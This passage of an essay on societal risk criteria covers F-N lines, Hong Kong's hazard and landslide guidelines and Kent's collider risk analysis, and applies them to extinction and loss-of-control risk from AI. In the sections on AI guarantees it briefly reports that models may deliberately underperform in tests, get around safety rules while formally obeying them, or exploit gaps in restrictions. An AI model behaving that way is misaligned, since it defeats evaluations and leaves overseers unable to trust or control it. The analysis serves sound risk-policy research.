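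The rules also reward safety work differently. An operator who reduces the chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a billion still gets no credit under the zero rule. The near-zero rule gives credit once the chance falls to e, but none for reducing it further.

To satisfy the zero rule, an operator has to show that the accident cannot happen. A long run without accidents never brings a statistical estimate down to exactly zero. A curve of the form C/N^a doesn't reach zero either, however large N becomes, so the analyst needs a physical reason for the curve to end. The near-zero rule requires only an estimate, but the estimate has to be believable. Bengtsson, Holmberg and colleagues (2011), in *Probabilistic Safety Goals for Nuclear Power Plants*, a study for Sweden's radiation safety authority, report that regulators usually avoid applying probability limits strictly, because the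 many uncertainties make it hard to demonstrate that a plant complies. Calculated risks also tended to rise as analysts widened their studies and revised their data, so a plant could pass one year and fail a later assessment without having become more dangerous.

### Capping what could happen

Engineers can sometimes meet the zero rule by limiting the size of the worst accident instead of its probability. The simplest way is to keep less of the dangerous substance. For explosives, the distance at which a blast has a given pressure grows roughly with the cube root of the quantity. Suppose an explosion at a store could kill everyone within 200 metres. At the density of Hong Kong's built-up land, that is about 3,500 people. With an eighth of the quantity, the radius falls to 100 metres and the number of people within it to about 860, which is below the ceiling.

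Distance has the same effect, as when Hong Kong moved its explosives depot. Walls that stop one part of a stock from setting off the rest also help. These measures limit the damage whatever starts the accident. An analyst who overlooks sabotage or a defective weld will get the frequency of accidents wrong, but the stock still cannot release more energy than it contains. Taleb and colleagues recommend the same approach for systems of all kinds, using barriers and separation between parts so that mistakes stay local and people can learn from them.

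A nuclear reactor needs a large amount of radioactive material to work, so its designers cannot rely on keeping the stock small. The industry applies the idea of "practical elimination" to accidents that could cause a large release, or a release too early for people nearby to be protected in time. Under the International Atomic Energy Agency's design requirements for nuclear power plants, designers may consider a condition practically eliminated if it is physically impossible or if they can say with a high level of confidence that it is extremely unlikely.

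The definition accepts both the zero rule and a version of the near-zero rule. At Three Mile Island, hydrogen from the damaged core ignited and produced about half the pressure that the containment building was designed to withstand. In some reactors, nitrogen fills the containment and makes a hydrogen explosion physically impossible, because hydrogen cannot burn without oxygen. Nothing makes it physically impossible for a reactor's main steel vessel to rupture suddenly, so designers rely on careful manufacture and inspection to argue that a rupture is extremely unlikely.

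Germany adopted a stricter requirement in a 1994 amendment to its Atomic Energy Act. An applicant for a new power reactor had to show that even accidents which the plant's precautions had practically excluded would not require drastic protective measures, such as evacuation, outside the site. Showing that a core melt was unlikely was not enough, because the building also had to contain the consequences if one happened. The requirement did not apply to reactors already licensed, and Germany banned new commercial reactors in 2002, so no plant ever operated under it. The amendment shows that a legislature can write a cap on consequences into law, but not that a full-sized reactor can meet it.

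### Fixed guarantees in other industries, and in AI

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI needs guarantees of this kind. Most of its authors work at SaferAI, which specialises in AI risk management. The paper compares nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and finds that all five combine two methods. Probabilistic assessment estimates the likelihood and harm of as many accidents as possible. Deterministic assessment checks whether the system would withstand a short list of severe accidents, however unlikely they are.

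An aircraft must be able to climb safely after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off, even though this rarely happens. A nuclear plant must keep its core cool after a major pipe breaks and a safety system fails at the same time. Banks must be able to survive a fixed scenario, such as a severe recession. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which certifies that submarines can keep water out and recover from flooding, goes further and does not accept probability estimates as evidence, because nobody can verify them. Engineers have to provide measurements, tests and records of materials.

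Touzet and colleagues conclude that some harms from AI are so severe that their probability "must be zero", and that developers should have to prove that it is. They explain why developers cannot do so with present systems. Engineers design a reactor from parts whose behaviour they understand, but developers train an AI model on data and do not fully know how it works inside. Nobody can list every possible accident for a system that has thousands of uses and may acquire unexpected abilities. The model may also get around a safety rule while formally obeying it, and nobody can safely stage a real loss of control as a test. They therefore call for research into AI systems whose safety can be proved, and into methods for understanding existing ones.

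They also observe that strict guarantees will probably become necessary at about the point where tests stop being reliable, because capable models may deliberately underperform in them. If so, developers cannot rely on test results to decide when to switch from estimates to guarantees.

The comparison with other industries supports a weaker conclusion than "must be zero". The engine test guarantees that an aircraft can survive one particular failure, not that it will never crash. SUBSAFE provides only "maximum reasonable assurance". The cybersecurity example is weaker still, since it relies partly on scores for the severity of known flaws, which don't guarantee anything. All five industries refuse to excuse certain named failures on the grounds that they are unlikely. AI developers could do the same without claiming to have eliminated the risk of catastrophe, for example by showing that a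 system stays within its permissions even if one of its safeguards fails.

### What could cap deaths from an AI system

Limiting how much gas a site can store works because all the harm comes from the gas itself. Inspectors can measure the gas, which becomes less dangerous with distance and does not multiply. An AI system does most of its harm through the machines it controls, the computers it can reach and the people who act on what it produces, so any cap has to apply to those.

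The maximum death toll of a narrow system can be easy to establish. If an AI system sets the doses on 200 hospital pumps and can affect nothing else, it cannot kill more than the 200 patients connected to them at any one time. Mechanical limits on the pumps might reduce the number further. An AI system that runs a chlorine store can release no more than the store contains, as long as it cannot order more. These caps hold even if nobody understands the model, so they avoid much of the difficulty that Touzet and colleagues describe.

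A general-purpose assistant with access to the internet has no comparable limit. Its developer could run it on an isolated computer, the nearest equivalent of moving a gas store to a remote island. But people would still read its output, and most of its value depends on that. If the output helped someone make a dangerous virus, the number of deaths would depend on the virus and on what that person could buy, and very little on the size of the AI model. Controls on laboratory materials would be closer to an inventory limit than any controls on the model. Even those would not cap the deaths once a virus was spreading, because the virus would multiply on its own.

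Computing power is the most obvious candidate for an AI inventory, since it is physical and measurable. But no equivalent of the cube-root rule converts computing power into a maximum number of deaths. Better training methods also produce more capable models from the same amount of computing, so a strict limit could become loose within a year. Anyone can copy a published model, and nobody can recall all the copies.

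Separating systems may be more useful. A fault in a model used by 1,000 hospitals could affect all of them, but if the hospitals were split evenly among 50 independent models, a fault in one would affect only 20. Taleb and colleagues make this argument for investments and crops, citing the Irish potato famine as an example of the danger of depending on one variety. Independence is difficult to achieve with AI because models trained on similar data by similar methods may share the same fault, and connected agents may pass errors to one another.

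Unlike gas in a tank, an AI agent pursuing a task may find and use a gap in its restrictions, so any of these measures has to withstand attempts to get round it. No known measure does this for a highly capable general-purpose system with wide access. Anyone who applies the zero rule and thinks such a system could credibly kill more people than the ceiling therefore has to oppose running it. Some proposed bans and red lines for AI rest on this kind of reasoning.

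### The objection that nothing has zero risk

Taken literally, the zero rule would forbid almost everything. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* considers the idea that a ban on causing a harm also bans raising its probability, even slightly. Nobody could then drive a car, since every journey slightly raises the chance of killing someone. The objection also applies to the largest losses, since people can imagine some way for almost any activity to lead to the end of the world.

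One reply is to count only credible mechanisms, as nuclear engineers have long done. *A New Treatment of Low Probability Events* (Critchley, 1984), a thesis on nuclear safety, defines a failure as incredible if it would need mechanisms "whose existence is beyond reasonable belief". This definition relies on a judgement about causes and gives no numerical probability. Taleb and colleagues offer a test based on experience. They argue that the earth has survived trillions of small natural variations, so people can treat ordinary actions of the same kind, such as scratching one's nose, as having practically no chance of setting off a global catastrophe.

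The reply works well for nose-scratching but less well for new technology, which has no long record. People also misjudge what is credible. In the fuel depot case, Hong Kong's highest court refused to let assessors dismiss a burst tank merely because they could think of no likely cause. Perrow's accidents began with combinations that nobody had thought of. The ruin argument also has an internal tension. Taleb and colleagues hold that analysts can recognise a worldwide danger from how connected a system is, without identifying how it would cause harm. If that is enough to justify a ban, a critic can raise the same objection about many useful technologies, but requiring a specific mechanism would leave out the dangers that nobody has thought of.

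A regulator could avoid arguments about mechanisms by choosing a minimum probability, e, as Hong Kong did. This replaces the zero rule with the near-zero rule, but someone has to choose e. *Risk Ethics* points out that nobody has proposed a credible way to derive such a limit, and doubts that it should be the same whatever the benefits of the activity. Accepting that benefits might affect the limit is a serious concession for a supporter of prohibition, because the ban was meant to stop benefits from counting.

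Another reply is that the ban covers only gambles people can avoid. Jonas accepts some risks, because nobody can live without affecting others, but he condemns staking everything for the sake of progress when people could keep what they already have. Perrow's recommendations and the case against genetically modified crops also depend on the alternatives. Some supporters of those crops say that they will prevent hunger and vitamin deficiency. Taleb and colleagues compare this to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty, and argue that better economic policies and ordinary vitamin supplements would solve these problems.

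This is a better answer to the objection about driving, because it explains why people may take everyday risks without pretending that those risks are zero. It also makes the ban depend on the factual question of whether people can get the benefit, or something close to it, without the gamble. For a gas store they often can, by using a longer pipe or a smaller tank. For advanced AI this is disputed. Jonas would probably have counted faster medical research as progress, and so not as an excuse for risking humanity. A patient whose only hope is a drug that does not yet exist might not agree that present conditions are bearable. The reply also doesn't cover cases where refusing the gamble would leave humanity exposed to another danger of the same size.

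## The view that the line continues to any death toll

Supporters of the extended line think that people may risk a loss of any size if it is rare enough, which for the largest losses means extraordinarily rare.

The argument starts from the premise that more deaths are always worse. A criterion line reflects this premise up to its last point, and it is hard to see why the premise should stop being true there. Hong Kong's graph, for example, distinguishes 200 deaths from 900 but not 2,000 from 2 million.

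On its own, the premise implies only that the permitted frequency must keep falling as the death toll rises. A limit that fell by 1 per cent for every tenfold rise in deaths would satisfy it. To get a useful slope, supporters must also hold that a death counts for at least as much in a large accident as in a small one, which requires a slope of −1 or steeper.

Extending a line of slope −1 adds little to the total risk it permits. An installation whose F-N curve followed 0.001/N from one death to 1,000 would have about 0.0075 expected deaths a year. If the curve continued to eight billion deaths, the total would rise to only about 0.023, because each tenfold increase in the maximum death toll adds about 0.0023.

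### Three lines extended to eight billion deaths

Hong Kong's upper line and the Dutch line are formulas, so anyone can calculate them for any death toll. Britain has only a point, 50 deaths at 1 in 5,000 per year, but HSE refers readers to techniques for extrapolating it to other death tolls. At slope −1 the point becomes 0.01/N. The three lines permit these yearly frequencies:

| Deaths | Hong Kong's upper line, 0.001/N | British point at slope −1, 0.01/N | Dutch line, 0.001/N² |
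|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ (1 in 1 million) | 10⁻⁵ (1 in 100,000) | 10⁻⁹ (1 in 1 billion) |
| 1 million | 10⁻⁹ (1 in 1 billion) | 10⁻⁸ (1 in 100 million) | 10⁻¹⁵ (1 in 1,000 trillion) |
| 8 billion | 1.25 × 10⁻¹³ (1 in 8 trillion) | 1.25 × 10⁻¹² (1 in 800 billion) | 1.6 × 10⁻²³ (1 in 64 billion trillion) |

The most lenient and the strictest lines differ by a factor of 10,000 at 1,000 deaths and by a factor of 80 billion at eight billion deaths. Almost all of the gap comes from the difference in slope, since the two lines with the same slope stay a factor of ten apart at every death toll.

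Even the most lenient of the three permits human extinction only about once in 800 billion years, which is nearly sixty times the age of the universe. Over a century, that is a chance of 1 in 8 billion.

The British government's NEO Task Force (2000), which studied the danger from asteroids and comets (near-Earth objects), applied safety standards to losses of this size. It considered an object one kilometre across that put a quarter of the world's population at risk. It concluded that even if such an object struck only once in 100,000 years, the risk would be well above what British standards treat as tolerable. The operator of an industrial plant with such a risk would have to reduce it.

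The extended British line, 0.01/N, permits an accident that kills a quarter of the world's population, then about 1.5 billion people, once in 150 billion years. The asteroid therefore strikes 1.5 million times too often. Smaller impacts also exceed the line. The Task Force's table includes objects that kill an average of 5,000 people about every 250 years, which is 2,000 times too often.

Regulators can't forbid an asteroid impact, and the Task Force used the comparison to argue for better telescopes and more research. For that purpose, it hardly matters if the line is wrong by a factor of a thousand, but such an error matters much more when regulators use the line to decide whether to allow an activity.

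### The collider and the 120 expected deaths

That question came up over the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, which smashes gold nuclei together. Before it began operating in 2000, some people worried that it might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would turn the matter around it into strange matter and eventually consume the Earth. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible, but two groups also looked for evidence that did not depend on theory alone. Cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years, yet the Moon has survived and stars do not turn into strange matter at any noticeable rate.

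Dar and colleagues used the behaviour of stars to calculate that the chance of the collider quickly destroying the Earth during its planned ten years was below 2 in 100 million (2 × 10⁻⁸), which they called a "safe and stringent upper bound". The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent disagreed. In *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004), he asked how improbable a catastrophe must be before an experiment may go ahead, a question that hardly anyone had examined.

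Kent first multiplies the bound by the population. With six billion people alive at the time, a chance of 2 × 10⁻⁸ comes to 120 expected deaths. This figure is an upper limit, since the bound is compatible with a risk of zero, which is what accepted theory implies. But anyone who relies on the bound alone has to be willing to proceed even if the true risk is as high as the bound allows. Kent thinks the collider would clearly never have received permission if it had been certain to kill 120 people. To bring the expected deaths below one, the bound would have to be below about 1 in 6 billion.

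Treating a tiny chance of killing everyone as equivalent to 120 certain deaths assumes that people do not prefer a gamble to its average result and that each further death is at least as bad as the one before. For every gas store, safety analysts multiply the probability of an accident by the number of people it would kill. Alvaro de Rujula, who led the panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to do this with the world's population. Anyone who rejects the multiplication for the planet needs to explain at what death toll it stops being valid.

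The physicists' comments suggest they had not thought much about what their bounds meant. Dar and colleagues wrote that it was safe to run the collider for 500 million years, which is 50 million runs of ten years. At a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁸ per run, the formula for repeated gambles gives a 63 per cent chance of destroying the Earth over that time. Busza and colleagues described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", although it allows 600,000 expected deaths.

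Busza and colleagues withdrew such comments after Kent criticised them. Their revised bounds ranged from 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵, depending on the assumptions. The weakest allowed 60,000 expected deaths. They declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable, and maintained that the theoretical arguments were enough. In a note added in 2015, Kent points out that the Moon would have had a 37 per cent chance of surviving even if the risk had been as high as these bounds, so its survival is poor evidence that the risk was lower.

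### From a radiation rule to everyone alive

Keeping expected deaths below one shows only that a risk is not obviously serious. To find a limit that regulators might defend, Kent used the rules for burying solid nuclear waste. Britain's National Radiological Protection Board required the risk of serious harm to the most exposed group to stay below 1 in 100,000 per year, and wanted operators to keep reducing it until it was below 1 in a million. Kent assumes that a typical accident under this rule would kill about five people.

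A frequency of 10⁻⁶ per year and five deaths give 0.000005 expected deaths a year. For an accident that kills six billion people to have the same expected deaths, its frequency must be

0.000005 / 6,000,000,000 ≈ 8 × 10⁻¹⁶ per year

Kent rounds this to 10⁻¹⁵, or once in a thousand trillion years, and argues that an acceptable risk should be far below it.

This is an extended line with a slope of −1 and a C of 0.000005. It is 200 times stricter than Hong Kong's upper line, but close to its lower line of 0.00001/N. Kent's figure is therefore a standard for risks that need no further reduction. Starting from the Board's outright limit of 1 in 100,000 would have given a figure ten times higher.

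The assumption of five deaths is open to challenge. The Board limited the risk to people in the exposed group, which could number from a few to a few hundred. If an accident killed 300 of them, the same calculation would give 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. A limit on each person's risk also does not shrink as the population grows. A catastrophe with a 1 in a million chance per year of killing everyone on Earth would expose each person to a risk of exactly 1 in a million per year. The nine orders of magnitude between the Board's figure and Kent's come from turning a limit on individual risk into a limit on expected deaths. There is good reason to do this, since the total number of deaths matters as well as each person's risk, but the Board did not do it.

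### Counting people who have not been born

Extinction also prevents future lives, and Kent makes a rough estimate of how many. Suppose that ten billion people are alive at any time for the next billion years, roughly as long as the Earth will last, and that each lives for a hundred years. The total is

10¹⁰ × 10⁹ / 10² = 10¹⁷ lives

or about ten million times the number alive today. Dividing 10⁻¹⁵ by ten million gives a limit of 10⁻²² per year. The estimate leaves out settlement of other planets, which would make the limit stricter still.

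Kent calls this step controversial. The Board's guidelines support it to some extent, because they give future people at least as much protection as people today. But protecting future people from buried waste is different from making sure that there are future people, and Kent admits that it is hard to say who is harmed if there are none. As a test, he asks whether killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone. Anyone who thinks it would not be has no reason to accept the stricter limit.

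*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the same difficulty in general terms. The expected loss from an event is its probability multiplied by the average loss if it happens, and for extinction that average depends on explicit choices about what to value. The paper also considers outcomes that a graph of deaths cannot show, in which people survive but permanently lose the ability to shape their future.

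Counting future lives gives the extended line a sharp drop at extinction, like Hong Kong's at its ceiling, although there is a clear reason for the drop to be there. Suppose a disaster kills 99 per cent of humanity and the survivors rebuild the population. On the 0.001/N line, its permitted frequency is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ per year. If the last 1 per cent die as well, the loss becomes 10¹⁷ lives and the permitted frequency drops to 10⁻²⁰ per year, more than ten million times lower. Hong Kong's line drops by a factor of only a thousand.

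### Kent's answers, and the asteroid test

One objection Kent discusses is that the limits leave out the benefits of the experiment. He replies that the comparison with 120 certain deaths already includes them, because people who knew what physics might gain would still refuse an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. He concedes that a limit of 10⁻¹⁵ could be too strict, because the collider might contribute to a discovery that saves many lives, and the chance of that, though small, could easily be larger than 10⁻¹⁵. But this would be an argument that the risk is worth taking, and the laboratory had told the public that the risk was negligible.

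Another objection is that such limits would halt science. Kent considers this premature until someone identifies activities that could not meet them. He thinks more theoretical work and some cautious preliminary experiments could have substantially lowered the bound for the collider. Another complaint is that people value things besides survival. Kent answers that policymakers count lives because nearly everyone agrees that lives matter, and no other measure has similar support.

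The objection he takes most seriously is based on comparing the new risk with existing ones. An asteroid ten kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years and might well wipe out humanity, so the natural risk of extinction from asteroids is between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁹ per year. People at CERN and Brookhaven discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is below about 10⁻⁹.

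Kent thinks that one danger does not excuse another. Everyone will die of something, but an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not defend itself by pointing out that this adds little to natural deaths. People may also be able to deflect asteroids, so the natural risk may not be fixed. He acknowledges that many thoughtful people find the test reasonable. His main demand is that society, advised by experts with no stake in the matter, agree on limits before anyone proposes a dangerous experiment.

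### Where Hong Kong's floor becomes the weaker limit

The asteroid test uses the same number as Hong Kong's frequency floor, 1 in a billion per year. Someone who applied the floor to larger disasters might read it as a flat limit, the same for every death toll above 1,000. It meets the extended upper line where

0.001 / N = 10⁻⁹, so N = 1,000,000

Between 1,000 and one million deaths, the flat limit is stricter than the line. The difference is a factor of 1,000 at 1,000 deaths and shrinks as the death toll rises. Above one million deaths, the flat limit is more lenient. It permits a frequency 100 times higher than the line does at 100 million deaths, and 8,000 times higher at eight billion.

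The line allows any one accident 0.001 expected deaths a year, whatever its toll. Under the flat limit, the expected deaths allowed grow in proportion to the toll, from 0.000001 a year at 1,000 deaths to eight a year at eight billion. The flat limit is meant to express special concern about large accidents, but it would allow an accident that killed all eight billion people to carry 8,000 times as many expected deaths as an ordinary gas explosion at the limit of tolerability.

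The same happens with the lower line, 0.00001/N, which reaches 1 in a billion at 10,000 deaths. A flat floor removes any accident just below it from the assessment, whatever the death toll. On the extended lines, such an accident would be acceptable if it killed 5,000 people, in the ALARP region if it killed 100,000, and unacceptable if it killed ten million.

This is not a fault in Hong Kong's guideline as officials use it, because no gas store there can kill a million people. A regulator who wanted a single rule for all death tolls could apply the flat limit from 1,000 deaths to one million and the sloping line above that.

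### Figures proposed for AI

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that AI developers mostly set limits on what their models can do, not on how much risk they may create. Several people have proposed using numbers from other fields. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) describe how aviation and nuclear regulators set a maximum likelihood for a given harm, and recommend that AI companies and governments try the same. They say these figures should inform decisions but not determine them, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable.

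One of their examples shows how much the result depends on the unit. Under American aviation guidance, failures that prevent a plane from flying and landing safely should have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour. To match the expected deaths this allows for an aircraft carrying 300 people, an accident that killed eight billion people would need a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ per hour, or 3 × 10⁻¹³ for a year of continuous operation. This is close to Hong Kong's extended line. But an AI company may run a million copies of a model at once, and the result changes by a factor of a million depending on whether an "hour" means an hour of the whole service or an hour of each copy.

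In December 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which opposes building superintelligent AI under present conditions, published *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*. In it, a former ExxonMobil engineer says the highest single risk that well-run American refineries routinely accept is roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death. NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a mission, but astronauts know the danger and choose to go.

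The engineer then puts AI on the same kind of chart, using a 2023 survey in which the median expert gave a 5 or 10 per cent chance of human extinction. The essay argues that a risk this high would stop work immediately in a mature industry. It estimates that an international ban on superintelligence would reduce the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and heavy investment in safety research by another factor of 10. Together, these would reduce a 5 per cent risk to between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 20,000. The engineer does not expect this to meet the "Arthur Compton standard", the essay's term for a 3 in a million chance of extinction. The essay also notes that the survey figure is for the whole field, not for one project in one year, and that the comparison leaves out the benefits of AI and future lives.

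Compton was a leader of the American atomic bomb project, where some scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. In a 1959 magazine article, the novelist Pearl Buck reported him as saying that he would have stopped the bomb tests if the chance of catastrophe had been greater than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent looked for the calculation and could not see how there could have been one. The project's scientific report argued that a runaway reaction was practically impossible and gave no probability. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, told Kent through a colleague that Compton had probably made up the figure "off the top of his head", and that it was "far, far too large".

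The Compton standard is therefore a weak precedent. It is based on what one man said he would have accepted in a world war, for a danger that his colleagues thought they had ruled out. It is also very lenient compared with the extended line. With eight billion people alive, a three-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to 24,000 expected deaths, whereas the engineer's own refinery figure, extended at slope −1, would allow extinction only once in 80 trillion years.

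The best-known proposal for a yearly limit comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), written for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, quotes Russell asking for proof that companies can reduce the annual risk of losing control to "one in a hundred million, in line with nuclear reactor requirements". He used the same number in testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* reports that he said in that testimony that the risk should be no worse than the background risk from asteroids.

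On the extended-line view, neither comparison justifies the number. A reactor accident would kill far fewer people than extinction, so using the same frequency for both sets a flat limit. If the reactor accident killed 10,000 people, a line with a slope of −1 would require extinction to be 800,000 times rarer than the accident. The comparison with asteroids is one of the most lenient versions of the test that Kent rejected. Russell's limit applies to loss of control, which might not kill everyone. If it did, the limit would allow 80 expected deaths a year.

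| Limit | Where it comes from | Expected deaths among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 1 million, once | Compton's reported remark | 24,000 |
| 1 in 100 million per year | Russell | 80 a year |
| 1 in 1 billion per year | Asteroid test; Hong Kong's floor read as flat | 8 a year |
| 1 in 8 trillion per year | Hong Kong's upper line, extended | 0.001 a year |
| 1 in 1,000 trillion per year | Kent, present lives only | 0.000008 a year |

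The differences between these limits have no practical effect for anyone who accepts the estimates that Russell attributes to company leaders, which put the risk at between one in ten and one in three. Even the lower estimate, spread evenly over a century, is about 1 in 1,000 per year, or 100,000 times Russell's own limit. The choice of limit matters to people who think the danger is remote. A risk of 1 in 10 billion per year, for example, would pass the asteroid test but exceed Hong Kong's extended line by a factor of 800.

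### Beyond the accidents that set the line

One objection is that nobody drew these lines with such losses in mind. HSE hesitated to apply the British point even to a burst dam, and extending it from 50 deaths to eight billion multiplies the death toll by 160 million. The losses also differ in kind, because the rest of the country can treat the injured, support the families and rebuild after an explosion that kills 50 people, but there may be nobody to do this after a disaster that kills most of humanity.

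Supporters can reply that this is a reason for a stricter limit, and that the extended line is at least a reasonable upper bound. That is a good answer to anyone who wants to be more lenient about extinction than about gas explosions. But supporters who give it can no longer claim that the number follows from standards society has already accepted, because deciding how much stricter the limit should be requires a new judgement.

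The slope raises a similar problem. If a line has a fixed value at one death, each change of 0.1 in its slope changes the permitted frequency of eight billion deaths by about a factor of ten, because the two death tolls are almost ten orders of magnitude apart. At 1,000 deaths, the same change makes a difference of only a factor of two. Engineers' disagreements about the slope therefore have little effect on the limits for a chemical plant but a large effect on the limit for extinction. With a slope of −0.5, Hong Kong's line would permit extinction at about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per year, close to Russell's number.

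A slope of −1 is arguably the most neutral choice, because it gives every death the same weight. The Dutch slope of −2 makes the weight of each death grow with the size of the accident. In an accident that kills 100 people, each death counts 100 times as much as a death in an accident that kills one person, which might reflect the shock to a community. At eight billion deaths, each one counts eight billion times as much. Probably no one who supported the Dutch line for industrial sites would defend that weighting. The extreme figure in the last column of the first table is therefore better evidence against extending steep lines than it is of how rare extinction ought to be.

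### What the activity is worth

The lines also leave out benefits. This is reasonable for gas stores, which bring roughly similar benefits and usually have alternatives, so one limit suits most of them. Kent's reply, that people would refuse the collider if it killed 120 people, depends on the modest practical value of one physics experiment. The reply is much weaker for a technology that might save many lives.

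About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI prevented 1 per cent of these deaths, it would save 600,000 lives a year. If only people now alive count, and a life saved is equal to a life lost, this benefit would offset a yearly extinction risk of 600,000 in eight billion, or about 1 in 13,000, which is 600 million times what Hong Kong's extended line permits. If the 10¹⁷ future lives that extinction would prevent also count, but benefits to future people do not, the benefit would offset a yearly risk of 6 × 10⁻¹², which is still about 50 times what the line permits.

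Few people would accept a 1 in 13,000 chance of extinction every year based on this calculation. The people at risk have not agreed to it, and there may be safer ways to get the same medical advances. But a supporter of the extended line can't dismiss the calculation as a mistake, because it relies on expected deaths, as does the argument for the line.

Economic models give very different answers about how much extinction risk is acceptable, depending on how they value wealth. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) asks how much of this risk a planner would accept in return for faster growth from AI. In one version, the risk rises as people consume more. The answer depends on θ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If θ is above 1, there is a limit to how much better wealth can make life, and the planner accepts very little risk however fast the economy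 grows. If θ is 1 or below, the planner accepts much more risk, and the amount increases with the growth rate.

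## The view that the criterion says nothing past its end point

On the third view, a graph drawn for hazardous installations cannot support conclusions about the deaths of millions, so it justifies neither prohibition nor an extended line. A planning authority makes a criterion line for a particular job and has decided nothing about death tolls beyond its end point. Someone with wider powers must decide separately about larger losses.

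The origin of Hong Kong's guideline fits this view. According to *The Environment*, a committee on land-use planning endorsed the interim limits. Such a committee can have a tank moved or oppose a block of flats, but it was not asked to decide what risks a whole society should run. The government provided stronger evidence a few years later, when it needed a criterion for landslides.

### A different limit for hillsides

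Natural hillsides cover about 60 per cent of Hong Kong. *Guidelines for Natural Terrain Hazard Studies* (Ho and Roberts, 2016) counts about 300 landslides a year on these hillsides between 1945 and 2013. Most hit nothing important, and since 1980 the landslides had killed 16 people, 13 of them in squatter areas. Officials worried more about rare, large slides. In 1990, 20,000 cubic metres of debris came down a hill above the town of Tuen Mun and reached a platform of land that nobody had yet built on.

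The government's Geotechnical Engineering Office, which is responsible for slope safety, began research on calculating landslide risk in 1993 and needed a standard to compare the results with. It commissioned a study from ERM-Hong Kong, *Landslides and Boulder Falls from Natural Terrain* (1998), in which the consultant A. B. Reeves reviewed practice abroad and used the installation guideline as a benchmark.

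Reeves kept the guideline's upper sloping line, 0.001/N, and treated landslides like a man-made hazard, expecting Hong Kong's residents to hold the government responsible for letting anyone build below a dangerous slope. Treating landslides as a natural hazard might have justified a more lenient line, since people often tolerate more risk from nature than from industry.

The study found a limit of 1,000 deaths too restrictive for hillsides and raised it to 5,000. It called the range between the two figures the "intense scrutiny region".

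| Deaths | Hazardous installations (1993) | Natural hillsides (1998, interim) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | Unacceptable above 0.001/N | Unacceptable above 0.001/N |
| 1,000 to 5,000 | Unacceptable above 1 in a billion per year | Unacceptable above 0.001/N, intense scrutiny below it |
| More than 5,000 | Unacceptable above 1 in a billion per year | Unacceptable |

Suppose an accident would kill 2,000 people and has a frequency of 100 per billion years. If it is an explosion at a gas store, its frequency is a hundred times the limit, so the store fails the criterion. If it is a landslide, the sloping line allows 500 per billion years, so the risk is a fifth of the limit and calls for scrutiny.

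Differences between the two hazards help to explain this. The operator of a gas store can keep less gas or move to a remote site, but nobody can move a hillside, and tall housing blocks already stand at the foot of some. Making landslides rarer is also hard. Ho and Roberts warn that stabilising large areas of natural hillside may be impractical and may damage the environment. With a ceiling of 1,000 deaths, officials would have had to declare some sites unacceptable with no affordable way to make them acceptable.

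The government probably knew that the two standards differed. An official of the Environmental Protection Department, which also deals with the installation guideline, reviewed the draft.

### What may happen inside the band

The study included two versions of the graph, both with the band. In the preferred version, every risk below the upper line and up to 1,000 deaths is in the ALARP region, so nobody can call a risk too small to consider reducing. The other version adds a region of broadly acceptable risk at the bottom.

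A risk inside the band does not fail automatically, but it has to meet a demanding test of cost. ERM-Hong Kong proposed this formula for the most that a safety measure may reasonably cost:

maximum justifiable cost = expected deaths × aversion factor × value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life is the total people will pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. The aversion factor multiplies this value for accidents that people especially fear, and the study recommended a factor of 20 inside the band. The landslide in the example has 0.0002 expected deaths a year. At US$7 million per life, a plausible figure for Hong Kong, it would be worth spending up to $28,000 a year, or $2.8 million over a century, to eliminate the risk. If the only effective barrier cost $50 million, the developer could argue that building it was not reasonably practicable,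 but the operator of a gas store above the ceiling could not make that argument.

The official guidance doesn't explain who carries out the scrutiny or what a developer must show to pass it. The Geotechnical Engineering Office's *Landslide Risk Management and the Role of Quantitative Risk Assessment Techniques* (2025) includes the band in both graphs, but its text describes only the unacceptable, ALARP and broadly acceptable regions. The graph has also spread to Canada, where Porter and Morgenstern, in *Landslide Risk Evaluation* (2013), write that authorities typically approve a development if its risk is in the ALARP or broadly acceptable region, but say only that risks in the band "require intense scrutiny". Some dam regulators similarly require a special review for dams above large populations.

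The criteria are still interim. The Secretary for Works endorsed a staged approach in which engineers would try them at real sites before the criteria were finalised. In its 2025 note, the Geotechnical Engineering Office still recommends them, prefers the first version, and intends to finalise them once it has enough experience.

Engineers do use these criteria. *Recent advancement in the application of Quantitative Risk Assessment* (Li, Li and colleagues, June 2026) applies them to a car park, a group of greenhouses and a public toilet. All three stay out of the unacceptable region, and the justifiable spending on protection is at most HK$230,000 per site, far less than a typical barrier costs. But none of these sites could hold 1,000 people, so they don't show how the band would work in practice.

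### How far the precedent goes

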